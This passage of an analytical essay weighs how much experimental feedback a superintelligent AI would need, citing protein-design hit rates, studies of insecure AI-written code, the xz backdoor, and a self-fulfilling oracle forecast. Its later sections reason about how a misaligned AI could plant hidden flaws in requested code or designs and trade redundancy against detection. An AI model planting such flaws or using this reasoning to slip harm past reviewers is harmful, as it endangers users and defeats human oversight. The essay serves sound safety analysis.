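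Drexler's examples weaken the argument from simulation, because an AI wouldn't have to calculate everything about its machine if it could choose a design in which the unknown details didn't matter.

Drexler's examples also rely heavily on experiments. He says that engineers get the strength of a particular steel from a table, or clamp a sample in a machine and pull until it breaks. You can make a steel bridge three times as strong as necessary only if you know roughly how strong steel is. The 2023 post similarly replies that transistors are very reliable now because people did many experiments to find designs that worked.

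The commenter who sides with Yudkowsky also suggests building the experiments into the machine. The first version could try several ways of doing its job and keep whichever worked. The AI would then act in open loop while the machine ran a closed loop of its own. Living things show that very small machines can adapt this way. However, the machine would have to work fairly well before it could start improving itself, so the AI would still have to design the first version without feedback.

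### Amodei's limiting factors

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a former biologist, argues that extra intelligence helps only until something else becomes the limit. He borrows the idea from economics. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little by hiring more pilots. He lists five factors that can limit the value of intelligence: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, the built-in complexity of some systems, constraints from human society, and the laws of physics.

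The first two directly affect feedback. He uses "the speed of the outside world" to mean that cells, animals, machines and people take time to respond, however clever the experimenter is. Many experiments also have to happen one after another because each builds on the last. A superintelligence might complete a project in five rounds of experiments instead of 30, but each round would still take a week.

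The need for data is a separate problem. Amodei's example is particle physics, where researchers have plenty of ingenious theories but not enough measurements to choose between them. He doubts that a superintelligence would do dramatically better with the same measurements, though it might get a bigger accelerator built sooner. *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process* makes a similar argument and also uses accelerators as an example.

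Amodei still thinks more and better researchers could make the most important discoveries in biology at least ten times as fast. For instance, scientists knew about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, in the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for anyone to realise that it could be used to edit genes. They lacked the idea, and a superintelligence might have had it much sooner. He also thinks many discoveries don't depend on one another, so people could work on them at the same time.

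He rejects both the view that a superintelligence would transform the world in days and the view that it would add very little. The limits loosen over time, because intelligence can be used to find quicker experiments or build better instruments.

A new product can come quickly once the underlying technology works, but developing that technology can take decades. According to *Contra EY*, Moderna went from the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus to a first batch of vaccine in 45 days, but 36 years had passed between the first synthesis of that type of vaccine material and the first mass-produced vaccine made from it.

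From examples like this, *Contra EY* predicts that an AI would need human workers for at least 30 years. This prediction is probably too confident. Human projects also wait for money, permission and people who take the idea seriously, so we can't infer from their length how many experiments they needed.

### None, one batch, or a few rounds

It helps to separate three claims about how much experimentation an AI would need to design a dangerous technology, because people on both sides often argue as if it would need either none or a full research programme.

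| Claim | What happens | What the AI has to learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| No experiments | Someone builds one design and it works | Nothing |
| One parallel batch | Someone builds many designs at once and at least one works | Nothing, if someone else can tell which one worked |
| A few experiments | Someone builds a design, reports the result, and builds a better one | The result of every round |

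Yudkowsky's scenario needs no experiments. A scenario with one batch of experiments is more plausible, because the AI can be wrong about most of its designs and still succeed. A scenario with a few rounds is even more plausible, because the AI can find out why a design failed, but it then depends on people to report the results and may have to wait weeks for each one.

*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process* rejects the first two claims. Asked about trying many designs at once, its author says that even "10,000 shots in parallel" wouldn't work, because the necessary data doesn't exist yet. The commenter who mostly agrees with Yudkowsky is unsure about the first claim. He would choose yes if he had to, but he wouldn't bet on either side at even odds.

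The post's main argument supports the claim that some feedback is needed, but it doesn't show how much. If a superintelligence needed three rounds of feedback, Yudkowsky's exact scenario would be wrong, though the superintelligence would still be extremely dangerous. People would have three chances to notice something, and a reason to ask what the results were for.

### How often AI designs work first time

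No one can test a superintelligence, but biologists now regularly use AI to design proteins and then measure what share of them work. This share, called the hit rate, gives some idea of how far design can get before any feedback.

The results vary widely with the task. In *One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft*, Pacesa, Nickel and colleagues (2025) designed proteins to attach to particular targets, and between 10% and 100% of the designs worked, depending on the target.

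Antibodies, the proteins that the immune system uses to recognise germs, have been harder to design. Chai Discovery, an AI drug-design company, tested up to 20 designs for each of 52 targets. It reported in *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* (2025) that about 16% of the designs attached to their targets, and that half of the targets had at least one design that attached.

Whole genomes have a lower success rate. In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues (2025) used AI to write genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. They tested about 300, and 16 (roughly 5%) worked.

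Even a 5% hit rate can be enough for someone who tests many designs at once. If each design has the same independent chance of working, the formula for repeated attempts gives the batch size they need.

| Chance that at least one design works | At a 5% hit rate | At a 20% hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14 designs | 4 designs |
| 95% | 59 designs | 14 designs |
| 99% | 90 designs | 21 designs |

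Suppose each test takes a week and 20% of designs work. Finding a working design will take five weeks on average if they are tested one at a time, but probably only one week if 14 are tested at once. The claim about one parallel batch is already true for tasks like these.

The antibody results show why the table is too optimistic. If each of the 20 designs per target had an independent 16% chance of success, about 97% of targets would have had at least one success. Only 50% did, evidently because some targets were much harder than others.

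These results are evidence against the view that biology always takes many rounds of trial and error, but they are much weaker evidence for Yudkowsky's scenario. The AI models learned from huge collections of natural proteins and genomes, and the virus designs started from a natural virus that scientists had studied for decades. Attaching to a target is also far simpler than building another machine.

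A machine with several new parts is much harder to get right in one batch. Suppose it has five, each with a 20% chance of working, and nobody can test them separately. About one design in 3,125 will have all five working, so a batch of 10,000 would still have about a 96% chance of including a success. If each part has a 5% chance, about one design in 3.2 million will work, and a batch of 10,000 would have about a 0.3% chance of including one.

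Now suppose that someone can test each part separately and tell the designer which ones worked. If each version has a 20% chance of working, testing 21 versions of each of the five parts, or 105 in all, gives about a 95% chance of finding a working version of every part. If each version has a 5% chance, the same result takes 450 tests. One round of results therefore replaces thousands of attempts in the first case and millions in the second, as long as parts that work separately also work together. *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process* gives reasons to doubt that they would, and finding out would take at least one more experiment.

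## Single answers that do harm through the person who uses them

Designing a new kind of machine may take several rounds of experiments, but a single answer can do plenty of harm with technology that already works. Suppose a bookkeeper at a small charity asks an AI for a web page where donors can log in and see what they have given. The AI writes the page in one reply. She tests it, has her nephew fix a button, and puts it online. Donors can see their own records, but neither she nor her nephew thought to try changing a number in the page's address, which lets anyone see other people's records.

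The AI supplied only text. The bookkeeper supplied the web server, the records and the decision to publish, and her nephew made the corrections. The AI gets no feedback that the page went online unless someone goes back and tells it, but the donors are harmed whether or not anyone does. A missing fact or a forecast can also do harm through the person who uses it.

### Flawed code and designs

The bookkeeper described what the page should do but not what it should prevent, and the reply met every requirement she gave. The flaw causes harm only if someone else finds and uses it before a reviewer or a scanning tool finds it. A faulty design may cause harm without anyone exploiting it. If an AI gets the load wrong in a plan for a balcony, the balcony may collapse the first time a crowd stands on it.

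These flaws are often accidents. Veracode, which sells code-scanning tools, gives AI models short programming tasks that they can complete safely or unsafely, then scans the results with its own software (*Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update*, 2026). Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives an average pass rate of 56% for more than 100 models tested over four years. The best of the 11 newest models, GPT-5.5, passed 68% of the time, and six of them scored between 50% and 53%.

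Other researchers attack the finished programs instead of scanning them. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, describes a test called BaxBench in which exploits succeeded against around half of the programs that worked correctly.

AI-written code that people have published looks better than the code in Veracode's tests. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites Schreiber and Tippe's count of 7,703 files on the code-sharing site GitHub that people had labelled as AI-written. A scanner found at least one weakness in 12.1% of them. The two figures don't conflict, because Veracode chose tasks where mistakes are easy to make, whereas many ordinary files contain nothing an attacker would want.

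None of this shows that AI writes less secure code than people do. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) notes that benchmark studies typically have no matching human-written code to compare with. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025), the paper behind the GitHub count, calls for experiments to make that comparison.

Asking for secure code helps only partly. In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, Andročec (2026) had two AI programming tools each build 100 web applications twice, once from a plain description and once from the same description plus a paragraph of security requirements. Adding the paragraph cut the number of problems that scanners reported by about a third. It also roughly doubled the number of outside software packages the applications relied on, and those packages brought more serious known flaws with them. Andročec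 didn't check whether an attacker could use any of the reported problems.

### What users notice

Users mostly check whether a program works. Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, gave 44 professional developers two tasks, one with GitHub's Copilot assistant and one without AI. The harder task was to let a program count a user's unread Gmail messages with the user's permission. With Copilot, 20 of 22 developers got it working, in 23 minutes on average, compared with 10 of 22 in about an hour without it.

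Nobody's code was fully secure on either task, with or without Copilot, although the developers knew the researchers would judge its security. Only four of the 44 said afterwards that their solution to the easier task was insecure, and only seven said so about the harder one. Copilot ran on GPT-4o, now an old model, so a current assistant might have written safer code. The developers' overconfidence has less to do with the model, and those working without Copilot were overconfident too.

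Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional engineers and watched them write code with an AI. None mentioned security in their first request, not even those who had just explained the relevant risk in the interview.

Of these studies, *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior* (Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini, 2025) comes closest to a planted flaw. The researchers asked 76 freelance developers to store passwords safely and gave some of them a version of ChatGPT manipulated to offer insecure advice. According to a summary by Bappy and colleagues, developers often trusted the bad suggestions and failed to check them properly.

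A misaligned AI could choose which flaw to plant and where, so readers would probably catch fewer planted flaws than accidental ones. But an AI that could only give advice couldn't use the flaw to break in. It would have to depend on somebody else doing so, or plant a flaw that causes damage on its own, like the error in the balcony plan.

### The xz backdoor

People have also planted flaws in software, though the best-known recent case took far more than one output. In 2024, an attacker using the name Jia Tan hid a backdoor in xz, a compression program that many Linux systems include. The backdoor would have let the attacker run commands on affected machines without logging in.

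*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) begins with a harmless contribution from Jia Tan in October 2021. In 2022, several people who were probably invented complained to the project's overstretched maintainer about slow progress and pressed him to share control. By the end of that year, Jia Tan could change the code directly. Jia Tan added the backdoor on 23 February 2024, almost 28 months after the first contribution.

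Even then the attacker had to keep making corrections. Within ten days of the release, a testing tool was reporting errors at the point where the backdoor started. The developers of another program, apparently unaware of the backdoor, were also removing a link it relied on. The attacker published a corrected version two weeks after the first and urged Linux distributors to adopt it.

The backdoor lasted less than five weeks. *How the XZ backdoor works* (Alden, 2024) reports that engineer Andres Freund noticed failed logins were using a lot of processor time and traced the cause to xz. Freund wrote that the bad versions had reached mostly pre-release systems, TechTarget reported.

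The xz attacker spent most of the 28 months earning the right to put code into other people's software. The bookkeeper gave her AI that right in a single message by asking for code. The maintainer in AISI's tests, who turned down an agent's malicious code, hadn't asked for any. A flaw is therefore much easier to plant in requested code, but it usually affects far fewer people. The flaw in the charity's page exposes the charity's own donors, while the xz backdoor could have exposed a large share of the world's servers.

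### One missing fact

A cook has agreed to make a pineapple jelly for a wedding in ten days, but she can't get it to set. She has tried more gelatine, less sugar and a colder fridge. She describes this to an AI, which replies that fresh pineapple contains an enzyme that breaks down gelatine, and that the heat of canning destroys the enzyme. She buys tinned pineapple and tries again that evening.

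She still has to get the proportions right. Suppose each batch with tinned fruit has a 30% chance of being good enough to serve, and she can make one batch a day. The formula for repeated attempts gives her

1 − (1 − 0.3)^10 ≈ 97%

over the ten days. With fresh fruit her chance per batch was zero, and a thousand batches wouldn't have helped. The AI changed the chance per attempt with one sentence, but the number of attempts depends on the cook's time, money and patience. The developer could switch the AI off as soon as it had replied, and she would still have ten evenings to correct her own mistakes.

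Restricting the length of the answer wouldn't make much difference either. If she already suspected the fruit, an oracle limited to "yes" and "no" could have told her what she needed.

Small hints help programmers in the same way. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which many developers missed a common security flaw while reviewing code. A good number of them found it once the researchers told them that the code contained a vulnerability, because they already had the skill and had lacked only a reason to look.

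This kind of help can fail at several points. The AI has to work out which fact is missing, and if the cook doesn't mention that the pineapple is fresh, she may get general advice about gelatine. The recipient also has to be able to do everything else, which a novice often can't. And the fact may be in any decent cookbook, in which case the AI has only saved her a search. The AI helps most when she wouldn't have known what to search for.

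A malicious expert would gain the same way the cook does, and keeping results from the AI wouldn't slow him down. The provider would have to withhold the fact itself, or someone else would have to limit his attempts, for instance by controlling the materials he needs.

### A forecast that brings itself about

Suppose everyone in a town trusts one AI's forecasts, and the local newspaper asks it how likely the town's bank is to fail this month. The bank has lent out most of its deposits, so it can't repay everybody at once. Customers ignore any forecast below 10%, but at 10% or more they rush to withdraw their money. A rush would raise the bank's chance of failing from 1% to 95%, not 100%, because a bigger bank might still rescue it.

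A published forecast q is self-consistent when q = f(q), where f(q) is the real chance of failure after people have read the forecast. Such a forecast is still correct once people have reacted to it.

| Published forecast | What customers do | Real chance of failure | Self-consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Nothing unusual | 1% | Yes |
| 5% | Nothing unusual | 1% | No |
| 40% | Rush to withdraw | 95% | No |
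| 95% | Rush to withdraw | 95% | Yes |

An AI that chooses its forecast for accuracy can therefore publish either a 1% or a 95% chance that the bank will fail. Both forecasts are accurate if published, but publishing 95% will probably ruin the bank.

In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes describe the same problem with share prices, which a trusted forecast can raise or lower by leading people to buy or sell. They argue that rewarding an oracle for accuracy doesn't determine which answer it gives.

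Scoring forecasts by squared error favours whichever outcome is more certain, however bad it is for the town. The penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it doesn't. If q is the forecast probability of failure, the average penalty for a self-consistent forecast is q(1 − q), or about 0.01 for the 1% forecast and 0.05 for the 95% forecast. An oracle that chose the answer with the best expected score would therefore forecast 1%. But if no other bank could step in, a rush might ruin the bank 99.9% of the time. The penalty for forecasting 99.9% would then be only 0.001, so the same oracle would give that forecast and start the run.

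It's also unclear whether training would produce an oracle that chooses answers by their expected score. Suppose developers train it on historical records, where its own forecasts had no effect on events. It might learn to predict what would happen if it said nothing, and answer 1%. It might learn to choose the answer it expects to score best. Or it might learn to report its honest estimate, allowing for how readers will react. In that case, 1% and 95% are equally honest, and some accident of its design decides between them. All three versions would give identical answers on the historical records, so the developers couldn't tell from the scores which one they had built.

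Rubi and Johannes think honest reporting is somewhat more likely than a search for the best score, because it takes less calculation. They also expect self-consistent forecasts to look good to their readers, since people usually don't take an action once they learn it will hurt them. A bank run is an exception, because each customer is better off withdrawing if everyone else does, even though they would all be better off if nobody did.

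The forecast does harm only if enough people read and believe it. If the bank's manager saw it first, he could borrow cash in advance. A government guarantee for deposits would also remove depositors' reason to rush to withdraw their money. A counterfactual oracle, which answers as if nobody will read its forecast, would give 1%.

### What a reader can check

In all of these cases the remaining defence is whatever the reader can find out before acting, and this varies enormously between answers.

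| Answer | What the reader can check first | What may show only in use |
|---|---|---|
| A formal proof | Every step, with a proof-checking program | Whether it proves what the reader really needed |
| The fact about pineapple | Whether one cheap batch sets | Very little |
| A login page | Whether it does what it should | What it allows when someone misuses it |
| A balcony plan | The arithmetic | A wrong assumption about the load |
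| The bank forecast | Whether earlier forecasts came true | Whether the forecast caused the run |

The bank forecast is the most awkward of these cases because the usual check, comparing the forecast with what happened, makes it look better. If the bank fails, the forecast was right, and people will trust the next one more.

Software tests can miss flaws because they cover only the cases someone thought of. *Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "fake fix" for a repair that passes the visible tests but leaves the security flaw in place. The team plans to run hidden security tests on repairs that developers make with and without AI. In a pilot, eight PhD students produced two fake fixes by hand and none with AI help. The team had expected the opposite, but the sample is far too small to mean much.

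Human reviewers can do better than they usually do. *SeRe* (2026) cites a study of Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser, in which only about 1% of reviewers' comments concerned security. It also cites a study of 3,126 open-source projects, in which thorough review was associated with fewer vulnerabilities but the number of reviewers made little difference. A second person who reads the code the same way may miss the same things.

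In an experiment with 150 participants, Braz and colleagues found that asking reviewers to focus on security made them eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. A checklist didn't significantly improve on that, even when it was written for the exact flaws in the code. In *The AI tool can’t make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) found that developers working with AI put convenience before security, but that explicit instructions could correct this.

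The AI can also do some of the checking. When Mousavi and colleagues went back to the developers' conversations and asked Copilot to improve the code's security, it fixed 13 of 14 cases of one flaw and 42% of another. It didn't mention three of the flaws in the Gmail programs. Newer models are much better at finding vulnerabilities, as Mozilla's work on Firefox shows, so a careful reader can now get a far more thorough check than those developers could. A reader who worries that the AI planted the flaw should ask a different system.

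### Answers that have to work first time

There is a good argument that this leaves a misaligned AI with fairly poor options. If it never learns what happened, it can't correct its plan. That makes most long plans less likely to work, along with plans that depend on how particular people will react and new technologies designed from theory. The xz attacker spent two years preparing and controlled the official releases, but still needed a second version within two weeks.

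The plans that survive are mostly simple, like one wrong number in a design, or redundant, with several parts any one of which would be enough. But adding parts also makes the plan easier to detect. Suppose each hidden flaw independently has a 30% chance of doing what the AI wants, so that with five flaws there is an 83% chance that at least one does. If the reader has a 20% chance of noticing each flaw and discards the whole answer on finding one, the plan's chance of success is 24% with one flaw and only 27% with five.

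The argument is much weaker when the reader makes the corrections. The cook will keep adjusting her recipe because she wants the jelly, and a malicious user would do the same with a plan he wanted to carry out. Even an innocent reader can help without knowing it, as the bookkeeper's nephew did when he repaired the button and kept a seriously flawed page in use.

An AI that talks to many people can also do harm even if it fails with most of them. If a popular model gave 10,000 people code with the same weakness, and 1% of them used it in an important system, 100 important systems would have the weakness without the AI learning about any of them. But a security researcher who found the weakness in one of those systems would know what to look for in the other 99.
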